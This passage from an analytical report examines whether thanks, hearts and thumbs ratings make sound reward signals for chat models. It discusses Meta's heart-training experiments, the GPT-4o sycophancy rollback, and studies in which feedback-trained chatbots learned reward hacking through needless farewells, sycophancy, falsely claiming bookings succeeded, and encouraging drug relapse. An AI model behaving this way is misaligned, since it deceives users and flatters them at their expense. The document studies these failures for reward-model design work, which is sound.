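None of these studies measured the signal rate directly, which would require checking a large sample of answers for correctness. Comparing thanks with thumbs ratings, surveys and continued use shows whether thanks correlate with satisfaction, but not how often satisfied users were mistaken.

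### What an angry message is about

Anger seems to be better evidence about an answer than thanks, although an angry user may be reacting to something other than the latest answer. A user who complains usually wants something fixed and so has a reason to say what is wrong. In the Google study, labelling models also recognised negative messages more accurately than positive ones.

Sometimes a user's negative words are about the task rather than the answer. One student in Ammari and colleagues' collection wrote "This exam is killing me" while asking for help. Another opened with "yo chatgpt i am wildly unhappy". One coder labelled that second message as frustration and the other as treating ChatGPT like a person, and after discussion they agreed on the latter label. Its sentiment score would probably have been strongly negative, although the message didn't mention any answer.

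Users can also be angry about earlier answers. A student debugging assembly code complained that "all these dont work", referring to several attempts. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback concerns the most recent answer, which gives every message a target, but they acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise an earlier one. The assumption is most harmful in long conversations, where frustration builds up. In the Google study, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones.

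Users also get angry at correct answers. When ChatGPT told a student that it couldn't see the two pages of a colouring book they wanted to compare, the student replied "dumbass" and left. If ChatGPT had no access to the images, its answer was honest. *WildFeedback* has a category of dissatisfaction called "unrealistic expectation" for users who won't accept a chatbot's limitations, and human annotators assigned it about 5 percent of the dissatisfaction they found. But Shi and colleagues still count these cases as dissatisfaction, and they use answers that provoked dissatisfaction as examples of what a model should avoid.

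Refusals are probably a small part of the problem in older logs. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5 percent of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1 percent in WildChat, and were no more common among answers that drew complaints. A product that handles more medical, legal or security questions could have a much higher refusal rate.

Some complaints are tests of whether the model will change its answer. In a 141-turn conversation about the programming language R, one student had already found that ChatGPT would do so under pressure. Later the student typed a malformed file name, insisted "ur wrong" when ChatGPT rejected it, and submitted the same line three times. ChatGPT kept its answer, which was correct. A labeller that trusted the student's complaint would have marked the answer as a failure, and a model trained on many such labels would learn to abandon correct answers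 when users object.

The same conversation contains the opposite confusion, a correction mistaken for praise. ChatGPT rejected a variable name that R allows, and the student replied "its fine its right", meaning that the name was valid. ChatGPT thanked the student. A labelling model could make the same mistake and record a correction as approval.

### Recording the parts of a message separately

These errors all occur because a single label has to cover the user's manners, their judgement of the answer and which answer they mean. A developer can avoid many of them by recording the three separately before choosing a training label. The following procedure combines precautions from the studies above, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

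1. **Remove what the user did not write as a reaction.** Set aside pasted error messages, quotations and fiction, and keep them for reference.
2. **Record the social signal.** Note any thanks, apology, greeting or insult, and whether the message is a closing turn.
3. **Record the evaluative content.** This is the part of the message that says something about an answer itself, such as which line of code is wrong. To find it, delete the social words and see what remains. Copy the user's exact words, and write "none" if there are none.
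4. **Record which answer it refers to.** This may be the latest answer, an earlier one, several, or none. Allow "unclear".
5. **Derive the label by a written rule.** Evaluative content gives a positive or negative label to the answer it refers to. A social signal alone gives no label, and the developer leaves that answer out instead of counting it as a failure or as neutral.

If a language model labels the messages, the developer should use a separate request for each field, since Hong and Potteiger's scores may have converged partly because one request produced them all. A short program can check that the copied words occur in the message, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did. The model also needs the earlier turns to tell what "its right" refers to. Two people should label a sample independently to show where the instructions are unclear.

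The fifth step may waste useful evidence by leaving thanks out, so the procedure keeps the social signal on record. The developer can have people check a sample of thanked and unthanked answers and work out the signal rate for good and bad ones. If the rates differ enough to be useful, the developer can change the rule to count thanks as weak evidence, without relabelling anything.

The table applies the procedure to six invented messages.

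| Message and situation | Social signal | Evaluative content | Refers to | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ok thank you!", straight after receiving a formula | Thanks, perhaps closing | None | Unclear | None |
| "thanks anyway", after two failed attempts to fix a printer | Thanks, closing | "anyway" implies that the help did not work | Both attempts | Weakly negative |
| "thanks, but line 3 still fails", after a revised script | Thanks | "line 3 still fails" | Latest script, and the one before | Negative, at line 3 |
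| "the first version was better, thanks", after a second draft of an email | Thanks | "the first version was better" | Both drafts | First draft preferred to second |
| "sorry, my mistake", after the chatbot defends a formula the user had called wrong | Apology | "my mistake" withdraws the complaint | The disputed formula | Remove the earlier negative label |
| "you idiot", after the chatbot truthfully replies that it cannot open a photo | Insult | None | Probably the latest answer | None |

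A keyword count would record four successes here because four of the messages contain thanks, but in three of them the user reports that the latest answer fell short. These messages are deliberately awkward, so the proportion in a real log would be different.

In "Thanks anyway", only "anyway" suggests that the advice didn't fix the user's printer. Deleting polite words too eagerly would remove it as well, so the labeller's instructions should mention such phrases. Even with "anyway" kept, the label is weak evidence of a bad answer, because the printer may have been beyond repair and the advice as good as anyone could give.

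The meaning of "Sorry, my mistake" depends on what the user is apologizing for. If they had typed "March" but meant "April", they would be apologizing for their own request, and no answer would need a new label. In the table, the apology cancels a complaint. It should not turn the negative label into a positive one, because people also back down when a chatbot is confidently wrong, and someone would have to check the formula to know whether the complaint was justified.

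"You idiot" gets no label because the user didn't say what was wrong. If the user had written "you idiot, you opened the last one", that factual claim could be checked against the log. If the chatbot had opened a similar photo earlier, its answer was false and the complaint was fair, however rude.

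## When courtesy is harmless noise and when it biases a reward model

Some algebra shows when the gap between the signal rates for good and bad answers is enough to make polite thanks useful for training. Let *q* be the probability that an answer is good, and let *g* and *b* be the probabilities that a good answer and a bad one draw a thank-you. The probability that an answer is good and draws a thank-you is *gq*, and the probability that it is bad and draws one anyway is *b*(1 − *q*). Adding the two gives the overall rate of thanks, *t*:

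$$t = gq + b(1 - q) = b + (g - b)\,q$$

Users thank even bad answers at rate *b*, and they thank good answers at a rate *g* − *b* higher. A reward model trained to predict thanks estimates *t*, but the developer wants to know *q*.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the same formula for any yes-or-no label that is sometimes wrong. The paper uses the probabilities of two kinds of mistake, which here are a good answer getting no thanks (1 − *g*) and a bad answer getting thanks (*b*). It requires these probabilities to add up to less than 1, which means *g* must be larger than *b*. If *g* and *b* are equal, *t* equals *b* whatever the quality of the answer, so the thanks contain no information about quality.

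*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* assumes that users copy only answers they like, which is the special case in which *b* is zero. That assumption doesn't hold for thanks if "good" means correct, because people also thank a chatbot for wrong answers they haven't checked, like the March formula.

### When more data is enough

Suppose that *g* and *b* are the same for all users, topics and moments. If two answers have probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ of being good, their rates of thanks differ by:

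$$t_1 - t_2 = (g - b)(q_1 - q_2)$$

Courtesy that every answer receives equally is random noise, and it cancels out when answers are compared. The answer more likely to be good still gets thanked more often, so the ranking stays the same. Courtesy only shrinks the differences between answers, all by the same factor.

Smaller differences take more data to detect. If a developer compares two sets of *n* answers each, chance alone will make their measured rates of thanks differ by roughly √(2*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*), the standard error. For the real difference to be *z* times as large as that, the developer needs about this many answers in each set:

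$$n \approx \frac{2z^2\,t(1 - t)}{(g - b)^2\,(q_1 - q_2)^2}$$

Halving the gap between *g* and *b* quadruples the number of answers needed, because the gap is squared, as long as the overall rate of thanks stays about the same. Suppose users thank a chatbot for 2 percent of good answers (*g*) and 1 percent of bad ones (*b*), and a developer wants to compare a version whose answers are good 60 percent of the time with one whose answers are good 50 percent of the time. The rates of thanks will be 1.6 and 1.5 percent, and the developer needs about 117,000 answers from each version for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. If users instead thanked the chatbot for 1.75 percent of good answers and 1.25 percent of bad ones, the developer would need about 460,000 from each version.

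Companies do work at this scale. Han and colleagues compared heart-reaction rates of 0.1 and 0.1097 percent, using a million prompts for each model. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.0007 to 0.0187 percentage points, barely excluding zero. They also treated every prompt as independent. If a few users gave many of the hearts, the true uncertainty was larger.

Answers in a deployment log don't come in pairs, but this alone does little harm when training a model to rank answers. Han and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had chosen between two answers to each prompt. They kept one answer from each pair at random, labelled it 1 if the annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't, and trained a classifier on these single answers. The classifier ranked pairs of answers only 3 percent less accurately than a model trained on the full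 pairs. But the labels came from annotators who were comparing answers, and their choices didn't depend on whether someone was about to leave the conversation.

### When the ranking reverses

Real users probably say thank you more readily at some points in a conversation than at others. In the invented example below, every signal rate is five times as high at a closing turn as in the middle of a conversation.

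| Moment | Thanks for good answers (*g*) | Thanks for bad answers (*b*) | Overall rate if 60% of answers are good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-conversation | 2% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Closing turn | 10% | 5% | 8% |

A single thank-you is equally good evidence at a closing turn and at an earlier one. In both cases, good answers are twice as likely as bad ones to draw thanks, so a thank-you doubles the odds that the answer is good. If 60 percent of answers are good to begin with, 75 percent of those that draw thanks are good.

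The rates themselves are biased, though. A bad closing turn draws thanks 5 percent of the time and a good mid-conversation answer only 2 percent, so a reward model that predicts thanks perfectly will score the bad turn higher. No mid-conversation answer can score above 2 percent. If a developer compares mid-conversation answers with equally good closing turns, the closing turns will appear five times better, and more data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

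The same thing happens if the developer skips the reward model and trains the chat model to imitate answers that drew thanks. Those answers are better than the log as a whole, with 75 percent good instead of 60, but they also include too many goodbyes. If a tenth of all turns are closing turns, they will make up 36 percent of the answers that drew thanks.

Signal rates can also vary with the topic and the user. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* gives the example of people who copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from casual conversation. A model that predicts copying would therefore score a good factual answer above an equally good conversational one.

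Menon and colleagues show that when error rates vary from case to case, the errors can change the ranking. They prove that the ranking survives if the error rates depend only on how likely the answer is to be good, are highest for borderline cases, and meet a further condition on how the two rates differ. Annotators who struggle with difficult cases might fit that pattern, but users saying goodbye don't, because they are more inclined to say thank you whatever the quality of the answer. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) finds a similar limit for search results. Its guarantees assume the same error rate for every query, and without that assumption noisy labels can favour the worse of two rankings.

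However, varying rates only do damage if they differ between the answers being compared. At Meta, the reward model scored four answers to the same prompt. If the user has just typed "that's all, bye", all four are closing turns with the same *g* and *b*, so a well-trained reward model would still rank them correctly. Comparing scores between prompts is less reliable, even for models trained on annotators' choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's attempt to identify difficult prompts from their low average reward scores. Long conversations tended to score lower regardless of difficulty, so the method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

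An answer can also make the middle of a conversation look like the end. Suppose a user who is fixing a spreadsheet asks for help, and one of the four candidate answers is "You're welcome! Have a great day!" Nearly all such farewells in the log came when users were leaving, so the reward model has little evidence of whether users gave thanks because of the farewell or because they were leaving. If it associates the thanks with the farewell, it will give this useless reply around a 5 percent chance of thanks and a correct formula a 2 percent chance. Training then rewards the chat model for ending conversations. Han and colleagues found an association of this kind in their training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

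### Measuring the signal rates

A developer can check for these problems before training a chat model. Researchers have published tests in which they add a phrase to an answer and measure whether its score rises. The other checks below follow mainly from the formula, and the published work supports them only in part.

The most direct check is to measure *g* and *b*. Experts judge a sample of answers by running the code or working out the sum, without seeing how the user reacted. A random sample is inefficient because users give thanks for so few answers. At the mid-conversation rates above, the developer would need to check about 1,100 good answers and 1,100 bad ones before the gap between *g* and *b* reached 1.96 standard errors.

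It is much cheaper to sample answers with and without thanks separately. Let *p*₁ be the share of good answers among those that drew thanks, and *p*₀ the share among those that didn't. The developer already knows *t* from the log and can work out the rest:

$$q = t\,p_1 + (1 - t)\,p_0, \qquad g = \frac{t\,p_1}{q}, \qquad b = \frac{t\,(1 - p_1)}{1 - q}$$

Suppose 1.6 percent of answers draw thanks, and experts rate 75 percent of those as good, compared with 59.8 percent of the rest. Then 60 percent of all answers are good (*q*), and users give thanks for 2 percent of good answers (*g*) and 1 percent of bad ones (*b*). About 70 thanked and 70 unthanked answers are enough to reach the same threshold, although 150 of each would be safer because any one sample depends partly on luck.

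The developer should repeat the measurement for closing turns and earlier turns, for the main topics, and for habitual thankers and everyone else. Confirming that thanked answers are better than unthanked ones is not enough. In the example, the problem is that *b* at closing turns is higher than *g* in mid-conversation, which the developer can see only by calculating the rates. The experts would find that 75 percent of thanked answers are good at both points, and from that alone the developer might conclude that thanks are equally safe to use everywhere.

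### Predicting thanks with the answer hidden

The developer can also train a second classifier to predict thanks from the conversation up to the user's request, leaving out the answer. If this classifier does nearly as well as the full reward model, the reward model has mostly learned about the user and the situation.

A common measure for this comparison is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random answer that drew thanks than to a random answer that didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the invented log with a tenth of its turns at closings, three imaginary classifiers would get these scores:

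| What the classifier can tell | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Only whether the answer is good | 0.58 |
| Only whether it is a closing turn | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.68 |

A classifier that ignores the answer would predict thanks better than a perfect judge of quality would. The developer should check how much the classifier's score improves when it is also given the answer. Here it rises from 0.63 to 0.68. Some of the classifier's success without the answer does reflect quality, since easy requests tend to get better answers.

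The same reasoning shows why a reward model that predicts user reactions well may be poor at judging answers. Han and colleagues' classifier predicted hearts with an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations later than those in its training data, but it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. They concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. If 60 percent of answers were good and only good answers ever received hearts, a perfect judge of quality would predict hearts with an AUROC of only about 0.70, because most good answers get no heart. A score of 0.85 therefore suggests that the classifier relied heavily on something other than quality, unless users reserve hearts for exceptional answers.

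Nie and colleagues report that Meta's models of user reactions could rely on the topic instead of judging the answer, but they do not describe a test with the answer hidden. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, show that a reward model can also learn about the people who supplied its data. They trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets of each of two datasets in which users had chosen or scored answers. Each comparison was missing from five subsets, so they could measure how much better the model predicted a choice after training on it. In one dataset, the model had memorised the choices of users with at most a secondary education. These users were similar to the others in English proficiency and in the topics they discussed, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

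The other dataset contained answers from 21 chat models. Which model had written an answer mattered most there, although the reward model could only infer this from the text. These findings are associations, and the data were deliberate choices and scores, not thanks. They still suggest a useful extra check, because Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on groups of users left out of training. For thanks, the developer could leave habitual thankers out of training and see whether the reward model then predicts experts' judgements any better.

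### Adding a farewell

A developer can test whether a reward model favours farewells by adding "Take care, bye!" to a few hundred mid-conversation answers and scoring each answer with and without it. The farewell doesn't make an answer more useful, so on average the score should stay the same or fall.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use this kind of test to search for biases of any sort. They have a language model edit an answer to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible, then calculate:

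$$\text{bias strength} = \text{average of}\ \left[\,r(x,\,y_{\text{with}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{without}})\,\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *x* is the prompt, and the two versions of *y* are the answer with the feature and the answer without it. They count the feature as a bias if this average is positive but an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better, usually prefers the version without it. They used editing models from three companies so that the result would not depend on how any one model edits.

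They tested Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. Seventeen candidate biases passed a first round of validation, and 10 of these were confirmed on new prompts. One of the 17 involved ending an answer to a Python debugging question with "Hope this helps!" Among prompts asking for the assistant's political opinions, the search found a preference for triple spaces between words. A similar search in *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six potential biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, from its scores for 50 pairs of answers.

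A reward model can be biased on only one type of prompt. Skywork-V2-8B favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts. The developer should therefore test whether the model favours replies with farewells on each topic. They should also separate replies to users who are leaving from the rest, because a farewell is appropriate there and a higher score for it would not be a concern.

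The edit itself can distort the result. *RATE* (2024) gives an example in which a language model was supposed to change only whether an answer began with a vowel, but also corrected its typos. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made the opening letter seem important. When the model rewrote the answer again to restore the initial vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so correcting the typos had caused the whole increase. *RATE* avoids this error by comparing the first rewrite with the second, since the language model has edited both. To test farewells, the developer can add a fixed sentence without using a language model. They should also add a neutral sentence of the same length to another copy, in case the reward model just scores longer answers higher.

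Deleting farewells from answers that already have them is also a useful reverse test. If the reward model favours farewells, those answers should score lower without them.

Standard audits may not detect a preference for farewells. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *BiasReducer* (2026) covers seven features, including length, formatting, emoji and sycophancy, but not thanks or farewells. Han and colleagues checked their heart classifier for length bias and found a correlation of only 0.10 between score and length, but the high-scoring answers were often farewells. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a reward model into a readable list of criteria, which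 might reveal biases nobody thought to test for.

A developer can get an earlier warning by counting how often certain features appear in answers. Nie and colleagues count features such as stock phrases and emoji, comparing preferred answers with rejected ones and checking the chat model's output after each stage of training. Counting farewells the same way would show whether they are more common in answers that users thanked the model for, and later whether the chat model has started to use them more.

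### Changing the user's tone

The last check tests whether the reward model responds to the user's mood. Suppose the user with the March formula returns and writes, "The total looks wrong. Can you check it?" The developer writes a second version, "Thanks so much, you're a star! The total looks wrong, though. Can you check it?" They also prepare two answers, one that finds the missing day and one that assures the user the formula is correct. The reward model scores both answers after each version of the message.

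A friendlier user message may raise the reward model's scores for both a good answer and a worse one. If it raises them equally, the better answer keeps its lead and training on answers to the same prompt is unaffected, although the scores become unreliable for comparing different conversations. A change in the gap between the scores is more serious. If the good answer leads by two points after a plain message but by only half a point after a friendly one, the reward model gives correctness less weight when the user is pleasant. A developer needs to repeat this comparison with many messages and answers to tell a consistent pattern from chance.

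Nie and colleagues report that Meta's models of user reactions gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns, which is some reason to expect a problem here. They don't describe a test like this one, and Wang and colleagues edit the answers, not the user's messages. If the developer uses a language model to make the messages friendlier, it may also make the request clearer. The developer should then take the precaution from *RATE* again and compare the friendly rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the plain tone, or write both versions by hand.

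## What happened when chat products were trained on hearts and thumbs

Meta has published the closest thing to an experiment on training with hearts. Han and colleagues trained three versions of one chat model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts, then let real users try each version.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to lasting satisfaction. To test the link, they checked which new users of Meta AI were still active in their second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day answers that a user gave a heart was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active. The same increase was associated with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down. The comparison controlled for factors such as how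 many prompts people sent on the first day.

It did not account for users' temperament. People who like a new product may both tap hearts and come back, whatever the quality of the answers. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the effect would be tiny at the rates Meta sees. In the live test, the version that gained the most hearts raised the share of answers with a heart by 0.028 percentage points. At the rate above, that would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02 percent.

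### The live test

Han and colleagues gave hearts no weight in the baseline version, a weight of 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. The heart scores came from the classifier described earlier. They then assigned users to the versions at random and counted the hearts on a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
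| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users did tap more hearts. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were already most common. The most visible change in the answers was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed.

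The helpfulness score fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one. Percentages are a poor measure of the loss, because only the differences between such scores matter. If these are raw scores, the helpfulness model predicts, by the Bradley-Terry formula, that expert annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to a typical moderate one about 52 percent of the time, and to a typical aggressive one about 56 percent of the time. Han and colleagues attribute the loss to competition between the goals, since the more a model changes to get hearts, the less room it has to improve in other ways.

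The answers also began to sound as if the conversation were over. Both versions trained on hearts said "bye" more often than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Many users would not miss "How can I help you further?", but some of the questions mattered more. When one user said their day was going badly, the baseline's reply ended by asking what was on their mind. The reply with the higher heart score ended by introducing a list of support resources.

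The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it replied with a farewell each time. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, raising the reward score through surface features without giving better answers. They saw it only in the aggressive version. However, in one of their examples from the moderate version, a user says hello and the model replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The moderate version's increase in "bye" was also about 60 percent of the aggressive version's, though its gain in hearts was only a third as large.

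In every million answers, the aggressive version gained about 280 hearts, a 28 percent increase, and used the word "bye" in about 21,000 more answers. Farewells probably earned few of the extra hearts. In the training data, they were twice as likely as the average answer to get a heart. At that rate, the additional farewells would have raised the heart rate by only about 2 percent. The count misses farewells in other words, such as "Have a wonderful day", but the warmer tone probably earned most of the extra hearts. The likely small effect of farewells fits the earlier explanation that the reward model credits them with hearts from users who were leaving anyway.

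Training on hearts also works against safety. People rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the reward model gave some proper refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples from its training data with a simple safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the data and relied on the separate safety score. Safety violations were still more than a percentage point higher in both versions trained on hearts than in the baseline.

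### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

The best argument for Meta's reward model is that it predicts how users will react to a new chat model. Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions of the chat model, none of them trained directly to win hearts, and had the reward model score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when they tried those versions. The researchers concluded that Meta could use the score to block the release of a version that would get fewer hearts.

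Ten versions are a small sample, but the correlation would be impressive even at about 0.80, the bottom of its 95 percent confidence interval. However, both sides of the comparison measure hearts. If the ten versions had given equally correct answers and differed only in warmth, predicted and real hearts could still have correlated perfectly.

In the live test, the average heart score predicted by the reward model rose by 18 percent in the moderate version and 33 percent in the aggressive one. Both figures are within the margin of error of the real increases in hearts, so the reward model was still predicting hearts reasonably well. But the three versions ranked in the opposite order on helpfulness, with the aggressive version lowest.

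This can happen even though Han and colleagues generally found that hearts and helpfulness rose together. Among models that haven't been trained for hearts, a better model may please people more. Training on the heart score favours anything that raises it, including cheerfulness and farewells, so the score can rise without a gain in helpfulness. The researchers recommend using it only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety.

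### Why Meta stopped rewarding thumbs directly

Another Meta team later decided against using these signals as a direct reward. In March 2026, Nie and colleagues described CharacterFlywheel, the process they used to produce 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices. They also built classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, write feedback, or tap a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

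In a small study, the classifiers for continuing and for thumbs-up largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues then found four biases that made the classifiers easy to exploit.

People often don't react to a clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, which Nie and colleagues call delayed feedback. The classifier therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions, even when the question made the good answer possible. For example, a chatbot that asked whether the March total should include the 31st would get no credit for avoiding a mistake.

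They also found an ending bias. Users typically tap thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the classifier learns to reward pleasantries. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with hearts in a different product.

The other two biases, mentioned above, are that the classifier relies on topic and on the mood of earlier turns. Topic is a useful shortcut because the ratio of positive to negative reactions varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Mood also helps predict reactions because a user who has enjoyed the last ten minutes may tap thumbs-up even on a poor answer.

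Version 12 of the model added to the team's doubts. Nie and colleagues track a win rate, which is how often a reward model scores a new version's answers above the previous version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50 and 65 percent. Version 12's was 70.7 percent on conversations from ordinary users but only 43.7 percent on those from internal testers. In a seven-day live test, people used the characters about as often as before (up 0.05 percent), but those who used them did so 2.9 percent less. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably.

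This is good evidence that a chat model can overfit to a reward model, but weaker evidence about thumbs. The main reward came from annotators' choices, and Nie and colleagues do not separate out the effect of the user signals. After the failure, they set a limit of 65 percent on the win rate, with 60 percent as the ideal. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. But the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emoji, so the limit may not fully explain the improvement. Emoji had become much more common in versions 11 and 12, although version 11 had been one of the most successful releases.

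Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that it could not reward emoji directly. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to imitation, because a chat model tends to copy the style of earlier turns, and the conversations used as prompts already contained emoji.

Another possible explanation is that the reward model could still reward cheerful words, and a chat model that writes more cheerfully may also add emoji. Either way, hiding farewells from a reward model may not stop the chat model from producing them. A developer would also need to check the conversations used as prompts and keep counting farewells in the model's answers.

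Nie and colleagues kept two of the signals, continuing and thumbs-up, but only for choosing training examples. They generated several candidate answers for each prompt, scored them partly on these signals, and kept the best one if its score was high enough. They then trained the next version of the model to imitate the kept answers.

Ranking limits the damage from these biases because the selected answer has to be one that an existing model would write anyway, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing the chat model towards whatever scores highest. It does not remove the biases, and an answer with a needless farewell can still rank first. The two signals may also partly correct each other, since a needless goodbye might attract a thumbs-up but make the user less likely to continue, although Nie and colleagues do not give this as a reason for their choice.

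### Rewarding replies instead of warmth

Before either of these Meta projects, researchers had found that continuing a conversation also has drawbacks as a signal. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several signals using logs from BlenderBot, a research chatbot Meta had released publicly. The logs contained 3.1 million messages from the chatbot and as many from users. For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the user's next message would show it. They then had the chatbot write 20 candidate answers and used the classifier to pick one, without changing the chatbot itself.

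Crowdworkers compared the chosen answers with the original chatbot's answers. They made 100 comparisons for the signal of whether the user replied at all and 200 for each of the other signals below. A language model checked 200 answers per signal for undesirable behaviour. The preference figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen answer won minus the percentage it lost.

| Signal used to choose the answer | Preference over original | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
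|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing answers likely to get a reply made the chatbot more controversial and no more popular with the crowdworkers. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into answering. Choosing answers likely to get a joyful reply halved the share of controversial answers and made the chatbot more popular. With only 200 answers per signal, the increase in controversial answers is borderline significant, and the differences in unfriendliness could be due to chance. The fall in controversial answers is clearer.

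These results seem to favour rewarding warmth, but they came from a measure with a five-word minimum, which hearts don't have. Pang and colleagues introduced the minimum because their sentiment classifiers struggled with very short messages and because a short reply may mean that the user has lost interest. It also meant that "ok thank you!" did not count as a positive reaction, so an answer that led to a quick, polite goodbye fell into the same category as one that led to a complaint. The chatbot could score well only by prompting a warm reply of at least five words, so it had little to gain from prompting a farewell.

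The researchers also point out a drawback of avoiding controversy, since people sometimes need to discuss injustice or an upsetting experience. Picking the best of 20 answers is much weaker optimization than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, which might have led to ways of getting joyful replies that did not appear in this experiment.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving thumbs is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

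The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

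The published account does not include a test of the same update without the thumbs, so it cannot show how much they mattered. It also does not cover thanks or farewells. The proposed cause is that people like answers that agree with them, which is a different problem from tapping a button out of politeness. Both this case and Meta's live test show how a new reward can weaken an existing one. When Meta added hearts, helpfulness and safety both got worse, even though their weights stayed the same.

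OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

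The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users choose, and how much they use the model. If training on thumbs teaches a model to please people in a way that is bad for them, that fault will look like an improvement in a test that counts thumbs. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over behaviour problems even when user results look good.

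### Users whose approval is easily won

A reward based on feedback can also cause harm when nearly all users give sensible feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulated users. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers trained the chat model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations, then collected new ones.

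In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking system returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Like the user with the March formula, they rewarded an answer that looked finished. In other settings, the chatbot learned to agree with extreme political views, to play down the dangers of risky decisions, and to encourage people who wanted to return to drugs. Harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training.

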